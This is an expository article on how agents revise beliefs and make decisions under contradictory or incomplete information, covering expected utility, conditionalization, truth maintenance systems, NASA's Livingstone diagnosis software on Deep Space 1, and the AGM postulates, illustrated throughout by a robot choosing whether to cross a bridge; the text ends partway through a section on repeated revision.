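# Decision procedures that stay consistent when beliefs change and information is incomplete or contradictory

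## What classical decision theory requires, and four ways the requirements fail

Decision theory is the study of the reasoning behind choices. Its normative branch concerns how the beliefs, desires and preferences of an agent, human or machine, ought to fit together. On the standard account, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility and update its probabilities by Bayes's rule when evidence arrives. Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* calls this combination "the paradigm of rational behavior in neoclassical economics". *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) presents both rules to statistics students as consequences of five axioms about preference.

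Both rules assume that an agent already has one coherent set of probabilities and utilities, but many agents don't. A doctor may have two test results that cannot both be right, and an engineer may learn that last week's conclusions relied on a broken sensor. Logicians, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed various procedures for such agents. These procedures differ mostly in the kind of consistency they preserve.

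### Expected utility and conditionalization

The best-known version of the theory comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1954. Savage separates three things. A state is a way the world might be that the agent cannot control. A consequence is an outcome the agent cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state: "walk without an umbrella" assigns a wet walk to rain and a pleasant one to dry weather. If u measures how much the agent values each consequence and P is its probability function over states, the expected utility of an act f is

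$$U(f)=\sum_i u(f(s_i))\cdot P(s_i)$$

and the agent should prefer whichever act scores higher.

Savage derived the agent's P and u from the agent's preferences. He proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy six axioms, then there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function fixed except for its zero point and unit, such that the agent ranks acts by expected utility (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). Preferences can reveal beliefs in this way because, for example, someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails presumably thinks heads more likely.

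Conditionalization is the classical rule for updating. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. After learning E, and nothing else, the agent's new credence in any proposition X should be its old probability of X given E:

$$Cr'(X)=\frac{Cr(X\cap E)}{Cr(E)},\qquad \text{provided } Cr(E)\neq 0$$

The agent sets the probability of every possibility that E rules out to zero and multiplies the other probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. If it thought one remaining possibility was twice as likely as another, it still does.

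The most influential argument for obeying the probability laws is about bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes an agent with credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. The agent will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $105 to get back $100, whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. One can object that this is a practical reason for a rule about belief, or that some people rightly refuse to bet, but the sure loss shows that the two credences are inconsistent.

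### What the theory presupposes

Savage's first axiom requires preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two acts, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is doubtful that a reasonable person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Savage also counts every function from states to consequences as an act, so the agent has to rank acts that nobody could perform, such as one that produces a miserable wet walk even when it doesn't rain. Most decision theorists now follow Richard Jeffrey and require only that an agent could fill any gaps in its preferences without breaking the other axioms. This weaker requirement leaves open what the agent should do while the gaps remain.

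The theory also assumes a single probability function, which assigns each event one number rather than a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among the four main challenges to expected utility, alongside infinite value, goods that are difficult to compare, and aversion to risk.

Classical decision theory also requires logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical truth and everything that follows from what one believes. This requirement follows from the arithmetic of credences, though it is not an explicit axiom. A logical truth holds in every possibility, and the credences of all the possibilities sum to 1, so the agent must give every logical truth credence 1, however long its proof. By the same reasoning, if A entails B, the agent must be at least as confident of B as of A.

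### The bridge example

A small decision problem shows how these requirements fail. A delivery robot must take a parcel across a river. It can use a bridge, which may be open or closed, or take a detour.

| | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | +10 | −10 |
| Detour | +4 | +4 |

If p is the probability that the bridge is open, crossing has expected utility 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. The detour is worth 4 either way. So crossing is better only if p exceeds 0.7.

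The robot has two sources of information. A map service gives p = 0.9, which makes crossing worth 8. A camera model, using images of the bridge taken from a distance, gives p = 0.2, which makes crossing worth −6. Later a technician finds that the camera is faulty.

Suppose first that the robot's planner works with plain propositions. It records "the bridge is open" because of the map and "the bridge is not open" because of the camera. In classical logic anything at all follows from this pair, a principle called explosion. The derivation takes three lines:

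1. The bridge is open, so either the bridge is open or the detour is under water.
2. The bridge is not open.
3. So the detour is under water.

Line 1 is sound because an "or" statement is true whenever either side is. Line 3 applies the disjunctive syllogism, the rule that if one side of a true "or" statement is false, the other must be true. The robot has no information about water on the detour, and the same steps would prove any other sentence, including "the detour is dry", "crossing is best" and "crossing is worst". *Paraconsistent Logics* dates the argument to the twelfth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits it to William of Soissons.

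People do not infer every sentence from a contradiction. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, electrons orbited without losing energy, although the electromagnetic theory it relied on implied that they must radiate, yet physicists did not go on to infer every sentence about electrons. A computer that applies classical rules mechanically, however, can derive any sentence from a contradiction. Contradictions are also common in databases, because operators make typing errors and entries come from several sources. Removing them beforehand is only a partial solution, since no general algorithm detects every logical falsehood. This is one motive for paraconsistent logic, a family of logics in which a contradiction does not imply every sentence.

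Assigning probabilities does not remove the problem if the robot adopts both figures. With credence 0.9 that the bridge is open and, from the camera, credence 0.8 that it is closed, the robot would be willing to pay 170 dollars for two tickets, one that pays 100 dollars if the bridge is open and one that pays 100 dollars if it is closed. Exactly one ticket would pay, so the robot would lose 70 dollars either way.

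A defender of the classical theory can rightly reply that the robot should never have adopted either figure, and should instead conditionalize on the fact that the map service reported 0.9 and the camera model 0.2. But the answer then depends on assumptions for which the robot may have no basis. If each source started from an even chance that the bridge was open, and their errors are independent, the map's figure amounts to odds of 9 to 1 in favor of "open" and the camera's to odds of 4 to 1 against. Multiplying them gives 9 to 4, so p is about 0.69, crossing is worth about 3.8, and the detour is slightly better. If both sources instead started from 0.4, the map's 0.9 reflects stronger evidence and the camera's 0.2 weaker evidence, so the combined figure rises to about 0.77 and the robot should cross. Averaging the two reports gives 0.55, which clearly favors the detour.

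So the choice depends on starting credences, which the reports don't provide. Bayesians disagree about how to set them. Subjective Bayesians allow any that obey the probability laws, which would permit the robot either decision. Objective Bayesians want credence spread evenly unless there is a reason to do otherwise, but how to spread it evenly is a long-standing controversy. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* treats the Bayesian approach as one of several ways to represent uncertainty, "elegant but imperfect", and notes that economic theory is unusual in recognizing no other standard of rationality. One alternative is a credal set, a set of probability functions used to represent an agent who can't settle on one.

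The news about the camera raises a different difficulty. Conditionalization handles a faulty camera well if the robot's designers anticipated the possibility. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.1 to a fault. A working camera would give this reading with probability 0.2 if the bridge is open and 0.8 if it is closed, while a broken one would give it with probability 0.5 in either case. Starting from even odds, the robot's credence p that the bridge is open is about 0.73 after both reports, which is already high enough for it to cross. When the technician reports the fault, the robot conditionalizes on it, the camera's reading no longer affects p, and p rises to 0.9.

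Now suppose the designers assigned probability zero to a fault. The formula has Cr(E) in the denominator, so the new credence after a fault is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Savage's framework gives no guidance either. Savage calls an event null if the agent is indifferent among all acts given that event, and an event that the agent is certain will not happen is null. So, given the fault, the robot ranks crossing, detouring and driving into the river equally. Conditionalization also makes certainties permanent. If a proposition has credence 1, conditionalizing on any evidence that had positive probability leaves it at 1, so a robot that becomes certain that the camera works will stay certain after any evidence it considered possible.

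Giving every possibility a nonzero probability solves this problem for a short list of states, though only for the states somebody thought to list. It fails in general, as Hájek shows in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* by proving that every probability assignment has uncountably many "trouble spots", which are genuine possibilities that it gives zero, an infinitesimal, a vague value or no value at all. Some mathematical theories of conditional probability cover zero-probability evidence, but the agent must then supply some conditional probabilities separately, because its ordinary credences no longer determine them. Belief revision theory instead uses a plausibility order, which ranks possible states from most to least plausible without numbers.

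The last failure can occur without any new evidence. Suppose the robot's maintenance log already contains the entries "every camera from batch 7 is faulty" and "this camera is from batch 7", but the robot has never put them together. If it gives both entries credence 1, the probability laws require credence 1 that the camera is faulty, so by the classical standard it should have ignored the camera from the start. Instead, the robot draws the inference at some later point, p rises from 0.69 to 0.9, and the robot switches from the detour to the bridge.

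Even good reasoners can change their credences without new evidence. In 1915 Albert Einstein worked out that general relativity entails the anomalous drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He became more confident in the theory, surely with good reason, without making a new observation. But conditionalization, on the usual reading, permits a change of credence only in response to new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology records several replies to the wider charge that the theory is too idealized, including that an ideal can be worth approaching even if nobody reaches it. That reply seems fair for judging finished reasoning, but it is much less useful to a robot at a junction that has to decide whether another second of inference is worth the delay.

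### Four senses of consistency

People who say that an agent should "stay consistent" can mean several different things, and the bridge example separates them.

Static consistency means no contradiction among the propositions an agent accepts at one time. The robot violates it by storing both "open" and "not open".

Support consistency requires an agent to hold a conclusion if and only if it still has grounds for it. Suppose the robot concluded from a camera reading that the bridge was closed. If it discards the reading but keeps the conclusion without other grounds, it violates support consistency, even though its beliefs may contain no contradiction. It would also violate support consistency if it dropped the conclusion along with the reading when a police notice independently supported it.

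An agent is consistent over time if it still prefers the plan it made in advance after learning the information the plan accounted for. Suppose the robot plans at the depot to cross if the sign at the junction is green. It violates consistency if it arrives, sees a green sign, and now prefers the detour even though nothing else has changed. Preferring the detour because of the technician's call is not a violation, since the plan did not account for the call. A 1988 proof by Peter Hammond makes this kind of consistency important to anyone who wants to replace expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories summarizes it, agents who do not maximize expected utility will be either inconsistent over time or non-consequentialist, which means roughly that something besides the consequences still ahead of them affects their choice. Defenders of the rival theories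 answer either that the proof does not apply to their rule or that the result is acceptable.

An agent has belief-action consistency if it chooses the action that is best given its current beliefs and aims. A robot lacks it if it has updated p to 0.9 and values crossing at 8 and the detour at 4, but takes the detour because its motion planner is still running the old route. The error is in how the robot turns its beliefs into action, not in the beliefs themselves.

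A procedure can satisfy one of these and violate another. The rule "keep only the latest report" guarantees that the robot never stores "open" and "not open" together. But if the camera's reading overwrote the map's, the robot has no report left once the technician declares the camera unreliable, even though the map's report was good. A robot that keeps every report with its source avoids this loss, but it holds both "open" and "not open" because both have grounds. An agent that never reconsiders a plan will never depart from one, but it will act against its beliefs whenever something unforeseen happens.

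*Abstract rationality* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2023) gives a more general account of what it means for attitudes to fit together logically. It treats an agent as a set of attitudes (beliefs, desires, preferences, intentions) and a theory of rationality as a list of which sets are rational. A set of attitudes is consistent if adding attitudes could make it rational, and complete if removing some could. It is closed if it already contains every attitude that it rationally entails. The robot that stores "open" and "not open" has an inconsistent set, since no addition could make it rational. The robot that has not combined its two log entries has a set that is not closed. Whether a robot with no opinion about p has an incomplete set depends on the theory of rationality, and the definition allows theories that require no opinions at all. The account also covers links between belief and action,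 such as the requirement that an agent who believes it ought to do something intends to do it.

One of their theorems applies to the faulty camera. They adopt the philosopher John Broome's notion of reasoning, in which an agent forms new attitudes from existing ones and never deletes any. Such reasoning can make a set of attitudes closed without making a consistent set inconsistent, but it can never make an inconsistent set consistent, because adding attitudes doesn't remove a contradiction. Dietrich and colleagues acknowledge that other accounts of reasoning allow removal. In their own account, removal happens through automatic mental processes outside reasoning, which a machine lacks unless somebody builds them. A bare set of attitudes also doesn't show which beliefs were grounds for which others, and the robot needs that information to work out which beliefs to drop when it stops trusting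 the camera.

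## Truth maintenance systems and the Deep Space 1 spacecraft

A truth maintenance system is a program that records the reasons for each belief and uses them to work out which beliefs still hold after a change. It runs alongside a problem solver, which does the reasoning and passes each inference to it. The truth maintenance system stores these inferences without interpreting the sentences in them. Jon Doyle published the best-known early design in 1979. In *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), Johan de Kleer proposed an alternative that can follow several incompatible lines of reasoning at once. In 1999, NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft carried a diagnosis program that used truth maintenance.

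### Doyle's system

Doyle's system has a node for every sentence the problem solver is working with. A node is "in" if the system currently has grounds to believe the sentence, and "out" if it doesn't. A sentence's node can be out without the sentence being false. If the robot has no information about the bridge, the nodes for "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is closed" are both out.

The grounds are justifications, each with an in-list and an out-list. A justification is valid when every node on its in-list is in and every node on its out-list is out, and a node is in if it has at least one valid justification. The out-list allows non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can cancel a conclusion drawn earlier. For example, the robot can trust its camera for as long as it has no reason to think the camera is faulty:

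| Belief | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|
| The camera reports "closed" | (empty) | (empty) |
| The camera works | (empty) | The camera is faulty |
| The bridge is closed | The camera reports "closed"; the camera works | (empty) |
| A detour is necessary | The bridge is closed | (empty) |

The first justification has nothing on either list, so it is always valid. "The camera is faulty" has no justification yet, so it is out. "The camera works" is therefore in, and the last two beliefs follow. Doyle calls a node an assumption if its current justification has something on its out-list. The only assumption here is that the camera works.

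Now the technician reports the fault, which gives "the camera is faulty" a justification. The system follows its records forward from that node and marks every belief that depended on it as undecided: "the camera works", "the bridge is closed" and "a detour is necessary". It then looks for a justification for each of them that is valid given the nodes already settled. "The camera works" has only one justification, which fails because "the camera is faulty" is now in. So "the camera works" goes out, followed by "the bridge is closed" and "a detour is necessary". The camera's report stays in, since the camera did report "closed".

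In a second run, the system also has a road notice that the bridge is closed, so "closed" has another justification, with the notice on its in-list. The technician's report invalidates the first justification as before. But the second does not depend on the camera, so the system puts "closed" and the detour back in.

| Belief | Before the fault report | After it, no notice | After it, with notice |
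|---|---|---|---|
| The camera is faulty | out | in | in |
| The camera works | in | out | out |
| The bridge is closed | in | out | in |
| A detour is necessary | in | out | in |

Both results satisfy support consistency, which a bare list of conclusions could not have ensured.

Justifications can be circular. Suppose the robot also has a rule that a closed bridge means heavy traffic on the detour, and another that heavy traffic on the detour means a closed bridge. If the system only checked whether each belief had a justification with believed premises, "closed" and "heavy traffic" would keep supporting each other after the camera failed, and the robot would keep both beliefs with no outside support. Doyle's system therefore requires every chain of support to start outside the loop. To enforce this, it marks beliefs as undecided before it relabels them.

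Some loops have no stable labeling. Suppose the robot calls a technician whenever no technician is coming, and a technician always comes when called. Then "a technician is coming" is on its own out-list. If it is out, its justification is valid and it should be in, but if it is in, the justification fails and it should be out. A program that doesn't detect such a loop will relabel the node forever, and de Kleer notes that detection takes a lot of computation.

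### Finding a culprit for a contradiction

Suppose the technician hasn't called yet. The robot believes the bridge is open, because the map service reports it and the robot assumes the map is current. "The map is current" has "the map is out of date" on its out-list. The robot also believes the bridge is closed, because of the camera. The problem solver has marked "both open and closed" as a contradiction, and that node is now in.

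The system traces the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it, "the camera works" and "the map is current", and selects one as the culprit. If it selects the camera, it adds a justification for "the camera is faulty", with "the map is current" on the in-list. "The camera works" then goes out, and so do "closed" and the contradiction. If the robot later learns that the map is out of date, "the camera is faulty" loses its only justification, and the robot believes the camera again.

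This procedure is called dependency-directed backtracking. Simpler programs backtrack chronologically, undoing their most recent choice first even if it had nothing to do with the contradiction. De Kleer compares methods on a small puzzle with three two-way choices. Trying every combination takes 24 lengthy calculations, and chronological backtracking takes 14. Tracking what depends on what and testing the constraints in a better order would avoid eight of those 14.

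However, the records contain no reason to reject the camera's accuracy rather than the map's. Rejecting the map's accuracy would have removed the contradiction equally well, and the robot would have believed that the bridge is closed. The system also considers rejecting only what programmers have labeled as assumptions. If they had entered the camera's accuracy as a fixed fact, the system could have rejected only the map, and the robot would rely on a broken camera over a good map. Conditionalization has a similar difficulty with a fault that has been assigned probability zero.

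### Keeping several sets of assumptions at once

Doyle's system works with one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer found this inadequate for diagnosing electronic circuits, where a program needs to compare incompatible explanations of the same fault. He also thought it was an overreaction to contradiction. If A and B conflict, only conclusions that depend on both are suspect, and it may still be worth working out what follows from each separately.

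In his system every belief has a label, which lists the minimal sets of assumptions sufficient for it. The label has to meet four conditions:

- The belief follows from every set on the list.
- Any other consistent set from which it follows contains one of the listed sets.
- No listed set leads to a contradiction.
- No listed set contains another.

A set of assumptions that does lead to a contradiction is a "nogood", and the system keeps a separate database of these.

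In the bridge example, let K be the assumption that the camera works, M that the map is current, and N that the road notice is current. With all three sources available, the database contains:

| Entry | Sets of assumptions |
|---|---|
| The bridge is open | {M} |
| The bridge is closed | {K}, {N} |
| Nogoods | {K, M}, {M, N} |

To find out whether a belief holds under some assumptions, the system checks whether those assumptions include one of the sets in the belief's label. The bridge is open if we assume only M and closed if we assume K and N. The database contains both conclusions, but the system never draws inferences from K and M together, so there is no explosion.

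When the technician reports the fault, {K} becomes a nogood and the system deletes it from every label. If there was no notice, "closed" now has an empty label and is out. If there was one, "closed" keeps the set {N}. But {M, N} is still a nogood, so the robot has to choose between believing the map and believing the notice, and it can't use the labels to decide.

The system computes a new label by combining old ones. De Kleer works through the inference from x + y = 1 and x = 1 to y = 0, using five assumptions A to E. The first premise has the label {A, B}, {B, C, D}, the second has {A, C}, {D, E}, and {A, B, E} is a nogood. Taking one set from each label and merging them gives four candidates:

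$$\{A,B,C\},\quad \{A,B,D,E\},\quad \{A,B,C,D\},\quad \{B,C,D,E\}$$

The system drops the second set because it contains the nogood, and the third because it contains the first. So the label of y = 0 is {A, B, C}, {B, C, D, E}. The system then updates the labels of any later conclusions this affects.

Circular justifications cause no problems here. If "closed" and "heavy traffic" justify only each other, both have empty labels. If the label of "closed" then gains the set {N}, the set propagates to the label of "heavy traffic" and back to that of "closed", which already contains it, so the updating stops.

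The main drawback is the number of possible sets, which is 2ⁿ for n assumptions. De Kleer argues that the system is practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because it stores only minimal sets and most contradictions show up in small ones. That is plausible for many problems, but not for all. Suppose a route crosses ten bridges, and for each one the robot has two independent reports that it is open. "The route is clear" then follows from any choice of one report per bridge, so its label contains 1,024 sets. For 30 bridges it would contain more than a billion.

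Withdrawing an inference also takes a lot of computation unless someone planned for it. Deleting the inference directly can mean restoring sets of assumptions that the system discarded long ago, which can affect every label in the database. De Kleer recommends attaching an extra assumption to any inference that might later prove wrong, so that the system can withdraw the inference by making that assumption a nogood.

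### Livingstone

A spacecraft with a failed valve needs one good explanation of the fault within seconds, not a complete list of possible explanations. Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, describe Livingstone, a program they wrote at NASA's Ames Research Center to diagnose and repair such faults. Its model of each component lists the modes the component can be in, such as "open", "closed" or "stuck closed" for a valve, and gives rules for how the component behaves in each.

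Suppose a valve receives a command to open, but the accelerometer registers no thrust. According to the model, the accelerometer would register thrust if the valve were open and the engine and accelerometer were both working, so at least one of the three must have failed. Livingstone records this combination as a conflict, which serves as a nogood, so the program can skip every diagnosis that contains it.

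Livingstone uses logic-based truth maintenance, rather than de Kleer's labels, to find conflicts. This method records the rules and facts behind each derived sentence, so it can trace a contradiction back to the modes responsible. When facts change, the usual version withdraws everything that depended on the old ones and then derives much of it again. *Fast Context Switching in Real-Time Propositional Reasoning*, by Nayak and Williams, presents a faster version, the ITMS, which Livingstone adopted. The ITMS adds the new facts before deleting the old ones, so if the road notice arrived together with the technician's report, "closed" would never be withdrawn. According to a University of Washington lecture slide, *ITMS = Incremental LTMS*, the improvement is frequently 80 percent, and the worst result was 5 percent slower, in 4 of 387 cases.

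Livingstone uses probabilities to decide what to blame. If τ is a possible change in the components' modes and O is what the sensors report, Bayes's rule gives

$$p(\tau\mid O)=\frac{p(O\mid\tau)\,p(\tau)}{p(O)}$$

The term p(O | τ) is 0 if the change contradicts the sensor readings and 1 if it implies them. Williams and Nayak concede that the term is difficult to estimate when the change does neither. In practice, the program goes through possible diagnoses from most to least probable, skips those that contain a known conflict, and keeps the first few that fit the readings.

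Livingstone then looks for the lowest-cost commands that restore what the spacecraft needs. One of Williams and Nayak's examples is an overheating engine on a craft with a second engine. Some of the valves leading to the second engine are pyrotechnic, so they work only once and take a lot of power to fire. The best recovery therefore fires only the two pyrotechnic valves it needs and uses ordinary valves for the rest. Livingstone can select both a culprit and a response because engineers supplied it with probabilities and costs. Doyle's system had no principled way to make these choices.

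In tests on a simulated spacecraft with 80 components, Livingstone diagnosed each of seven failures in at most 5.5 seconds, after checking between 4 and 16 possibilities. Even if each component had only two modes, there would be about 10²⁴ combinations, so the conflicts evidently ruled out nearly all of them.

### The Remote Agent experiment

Livingstone, the diagnosis program, flew as part of Remote Agent, which also contained a planner and an executive, which carried out the plans. *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, a release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calls Livingstone the "doctor". When something went wrong, the executive first requested a quick remedy from Livingstone, such as turning a device off and on. If that failed, it requested a new plan from the planner. If the problem was too serious, the software would wait for help from Earth.

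Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) describe Remote Agent's flight test in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*. The software could use 32 megabytes of memory and up to 45 percent of a 20-megahertz processor. It took control on May 17, 1999, for a run meant to last two days. The operators simulated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position, which Remote Agent could not distinguish from a real fault. When Remote Agent failed to turn the camera off, its plan no longer worked, and the planner produced a new one that left the camera on.

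The next morning Remote Agent did not shut down the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, but the team stopped the run, which had met about 70 percent of its objectives. They found that a programming error had left two parallel parts of the executive each waiting for a signal from the other. This had never happened in ground tests, despite thousands of opportunities. Livingstone's diagnoses were not at fault. This was a failure of belief-action consistency, because the plan called for an end to thrusting and the executive never sent the command.

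The team wrote a correction, but the mission's managers thought it hadn't been tested enough to send to the spacecraft. They agreed to a new six-hour run, which the team designed and tested overnight. The run took place on May 21, with the error still in the code, and included three more simulated faults. According to Rayman, in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, Remote Agent reactivated a failed electronics unit, then correctly attributed another fault to a sensor rather than the device it monitored. The last fault was a thruster stuck closed, and JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* reports that the software switched to a different set of thrusters.

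The sensor fault resembles the robot's camera problem, since a bad reading could mean that either the device or the sensor was faulty. Remote Agent diagnosed the fault correctly. But the team had chosen all these faults in advance, so the results are weak evidence about how the software would handle faults that nobody had modeled.

A real problem also occurred during the second run, when some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state and Remote Agent stopped the startup sequence. Nayak and colleagues consider this the correct response, but it left Remote Agent with beliefs that did not match the spacecraft's actual state. The mismatch was harmless, and the run met the remaining objectives. Truth maintenance can only keep a system's beliefs consistent with the reports it receives, and here the engine confirmation was missing.

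The version of Livingstone that flew also tracked only one diagnosis at a time, so it had no other to fall back on if the most probable one at some moment was wrong. Tech Briefs describes a successor, Livingstone2, that tracks several diagnoses, which recovers some of the advantage of de Kleer's approach without listing every possibility.

### Reusing the designs

Almeida and Casals (2026) argue in *From Doyle to AGM* that designers of present-day agents should revisit programs of the 1970s and 1980s such as Doyle's. Most theoretical work since 1985 has followed the AGM theory, a set of formal requirements for rational belief change. Its operations are intractable in the worst case, and it offers little guidance on data structures or algorithms. The older programs ran on the computers of their day and could update their beliefs step by step, but they had no general standard for judging whether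 the updates were rational. Almeida and Casals conclude that the older designs likely contain useful lessons for implementation and that the theory is now mature enough to combine with them. They leave the blueprints to later work.

Livingstone supports the claim about practicality, at least for a machine with a fixed list of parts and a modest number of modes for each. An agent that reads arbitrary text has no such list, and a person or program would have to identify the assumptions behind each statement before a truth maintenance system could track them. Beck (2017) analyzes a partial correspondence between Doyle-style systems and answer set programming, a later method for computing which conclusions a set of default rules supports.

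Combining the two traditions would not be enough for the robot to decide whether to cross. After the technician's call, and with no road notice, Doyle's system labels "closed" out and "open" in because of the map. But "in" is not a probability, so the robot cannot compare it with the 0.7 threshold for crossing. If the map and the notice conflict, the robot also needs to rank them before it can drop either. AGM theory also requires such a ranking, and Almeida and Casals point out that it offers little guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts.

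## The AGM theory of belief revision and its use in games

The AGM theory sets requirements for how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something that contradicts them. It is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, where repealing one rule can mean repealing others.

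The AGM theory represents an agent's beliefs only as a belief set, which contains the propositions the agent accepts and everything that follows from them. It has no counterpart to the justifications in a truth maintenance system. Gärdenfors, in *Belief Revision*, gives the example of a database with four sentences: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black. The agent must give up at least one of the four sentences, and logic doesn't determine which. If it gives up the one about white swans, it must also decide which of that sentence's consequences to keep. One that might be worth keeping is "All European swans except some of the Swedish ones are white."

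### The eight postulates

Let K be the agent's belief set, and let Cn(X) be everything that follows from X. Expansion, written K + p, adds the sentence p and its consequences and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). If p contradicts K, expansion produces every sentence there is. Revision, written K∗p, adds p and gives up whatever must go. The theory has eight postulates for revision, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* sets out along with much of the later work:

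| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | The new belief set contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | p ∈ K∗p | The agent accepts the new information. |
| Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds only what follows from its old beliefs and p. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K + p ⊆ K∗p | If p is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all. |
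| Consistency | K∗p is consistent if p is | Only a self-contradictory p can produce a contradiction. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K∗p = K∗q | The wording of the news makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K∗(p ∧ q) ⊆ (K∗p) + q | Learning p and q together adds nothing beyond revising by p and then adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K∗p, then (K∗p) + q ⊆ K∗(p ∧ q) | If q is compatible with the result of revising by p, learning both together loses nothing either. |

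The motive for the AGM theory is what Gärdenfors calls informational economy. Information is valuable, so an agent should not lose any unnecessarily. When new information is compatible with the old beliefs, Inclusion and Vacuity make revision the same as expansion. Revision is harder when the new information contradicts the old beliefs.

The usual way to handle it goes through contraction, which gives up a belief without accepting its negation. The Levi identity, named for the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision as a contraction followed by an expansion:

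$$K * p=(K\div\neg p)+p$$

To accept "the bridge is closed", the robot first gives up "the bridge is open" and then adds "closed". The candidates for what remains after the first step, called contraction, are the largest subsets of K that don't imply "open". The AGM construction selects the best of these subsets and keeps what they have in common. If it selects just one, the robot ends up with an opinion on every question after the revision, including questions it had never considered. If it selects all of them, the robot keeps only the new sentence and its consequences. Neither extreme is sensible, but the eight postulates allow both.

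### Revising the bridge beliefs

In 1988 Adam Grove described revision in terms of states instead of sentences. The agent ranks all possible states from most to least plausible, allowing ties, with the states that fit its current beliefs at the top. To revise by p, it takes the most plausible states in which p is true and believes whatever holds in all of them. Grove proved that this procedure yields exactly the revisions that satisfy all eight postulates.

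In the bridge example, suppose the map shows the bridge as open, and is out of date if the bridge has since closed. A working camera shows the bridge as it is, while a faulty one always shows "closed". That leaves four states, which we can rank in different ways:

| State | Map | Camera | Bridge | Camera shows | Rank in order A | Rank in order B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | current | works | open | "open" | 1 | 1 |
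| 2 | current | faulty | open | "closed" | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | out of date | works | closed | "closed" | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | out of date | faulty | closed | "closed" | 4 | 4 |

At first the robot believes it is in state 1. Then the camera shows "closed", which rules that state out. With order A, the robot now believes it is in state 2, where the camera is faulty and the bridge is open, so it crosses. With order B, it believes it is in state 3, where the map is out of date and the bridge is closed, so it takes the detour. The robot had the same initial beliefs and the same evidence in both cases, and both revisions satisfy every postulate.

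Order A would suit a robot whose cameras often fail, and order B would suit a robot whose map service is slow to report closures. Somebody has to supply the knowledge about cameras and maps needed to choose between the orders. If states 2 and 3 tie, the robot believes that exactly one of its sources is wrong but has no belief either way about the bridge.

Unlike conditionalization, a plausibility order determines new beliefs even when the robot learns something it had considered impossible, because the order also ranks the states the robot had excluded.

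Gärdenfors expresses the same information by ranking sentences according to their "epistemic entrenchment", or how reluctant the agent is to give each one up. Laws of nature, for example, usually rank above single facts because they explain more. In order A, "the map is current" is more entrenched than "the camera works".

### Revision as rational choice

In the economic theory of choice, f(E) is the set of alternatives that someone picks from the menu E. The choices are rationalizable if there is a single ranking such that, for every menu E, f(E) contains exactly the top-ranked alternatives in E. *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision* (Bonanno 2019) restates a 2009 theorem that applies this idea to belief. The alternatives become states, the menus become items of evidence, and the ranking becomes one of plausibility, so f(E) is the set of states the agent considers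 possible after learning E. The choices are rationalizable if and only if they fit some revision function that satisfies all eight AGM postulates.

An axiom that the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed for choices shows what this requires:

$$\text{If } E\subseteq F \text{ and } E\cap f(F)\neq\varnothing,\ \text{ then } f(E)=E\cap f(F)$$

If E lies within F, and at least one state picked from F is in E, then the states picked from E are exactly those picked from F that are also in E. A diner who picks fish from a menu of fish, steak and pasta should still pick fish when the kitchen runs out of steak. Likewise, a robot with order A picks state 2 from states 2, 3 and 4. If it also learns that the map and the camera have not both failed, only states 2 and 3 remain, and it should still pick state 2.

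Superexpansion and Subexpansion together are equivalent to Arrow's axiom, where F is the set of states in which p is true and E is the set in which p and q are both true. The philosopher Hans Rott found that the pair is also equivalent to requiring that an agent who learns "p or q" believe what it would have believed after learning p, what it would have believed after learning q, or what those two belief sets have in common.

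With finitely many states, Arrow's axiom guarantees a ranking if any set of states could turn up as evidence, but not necessarily if only some sets could. Suppose the robot would pick state 2 from {2, 3}, state 3 from {3, 4} and state 4 from {2, 4}. None of these sets contains another, and none contains state 1, the robot's initial pick, so Arrow's axiom never applies. But the picks form a cycle, so no ranking fits them. Bonanno's condition rules out such cycles.

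### Repeated revision

The postulates constrain how a single belief set may be revised. Freund and Lehmann (1994) point out in *Belief revision and rational inference* that the postulates constrain sequences of revisions much less, because whenever a postulate compares two revisions, both start from the same belief set.

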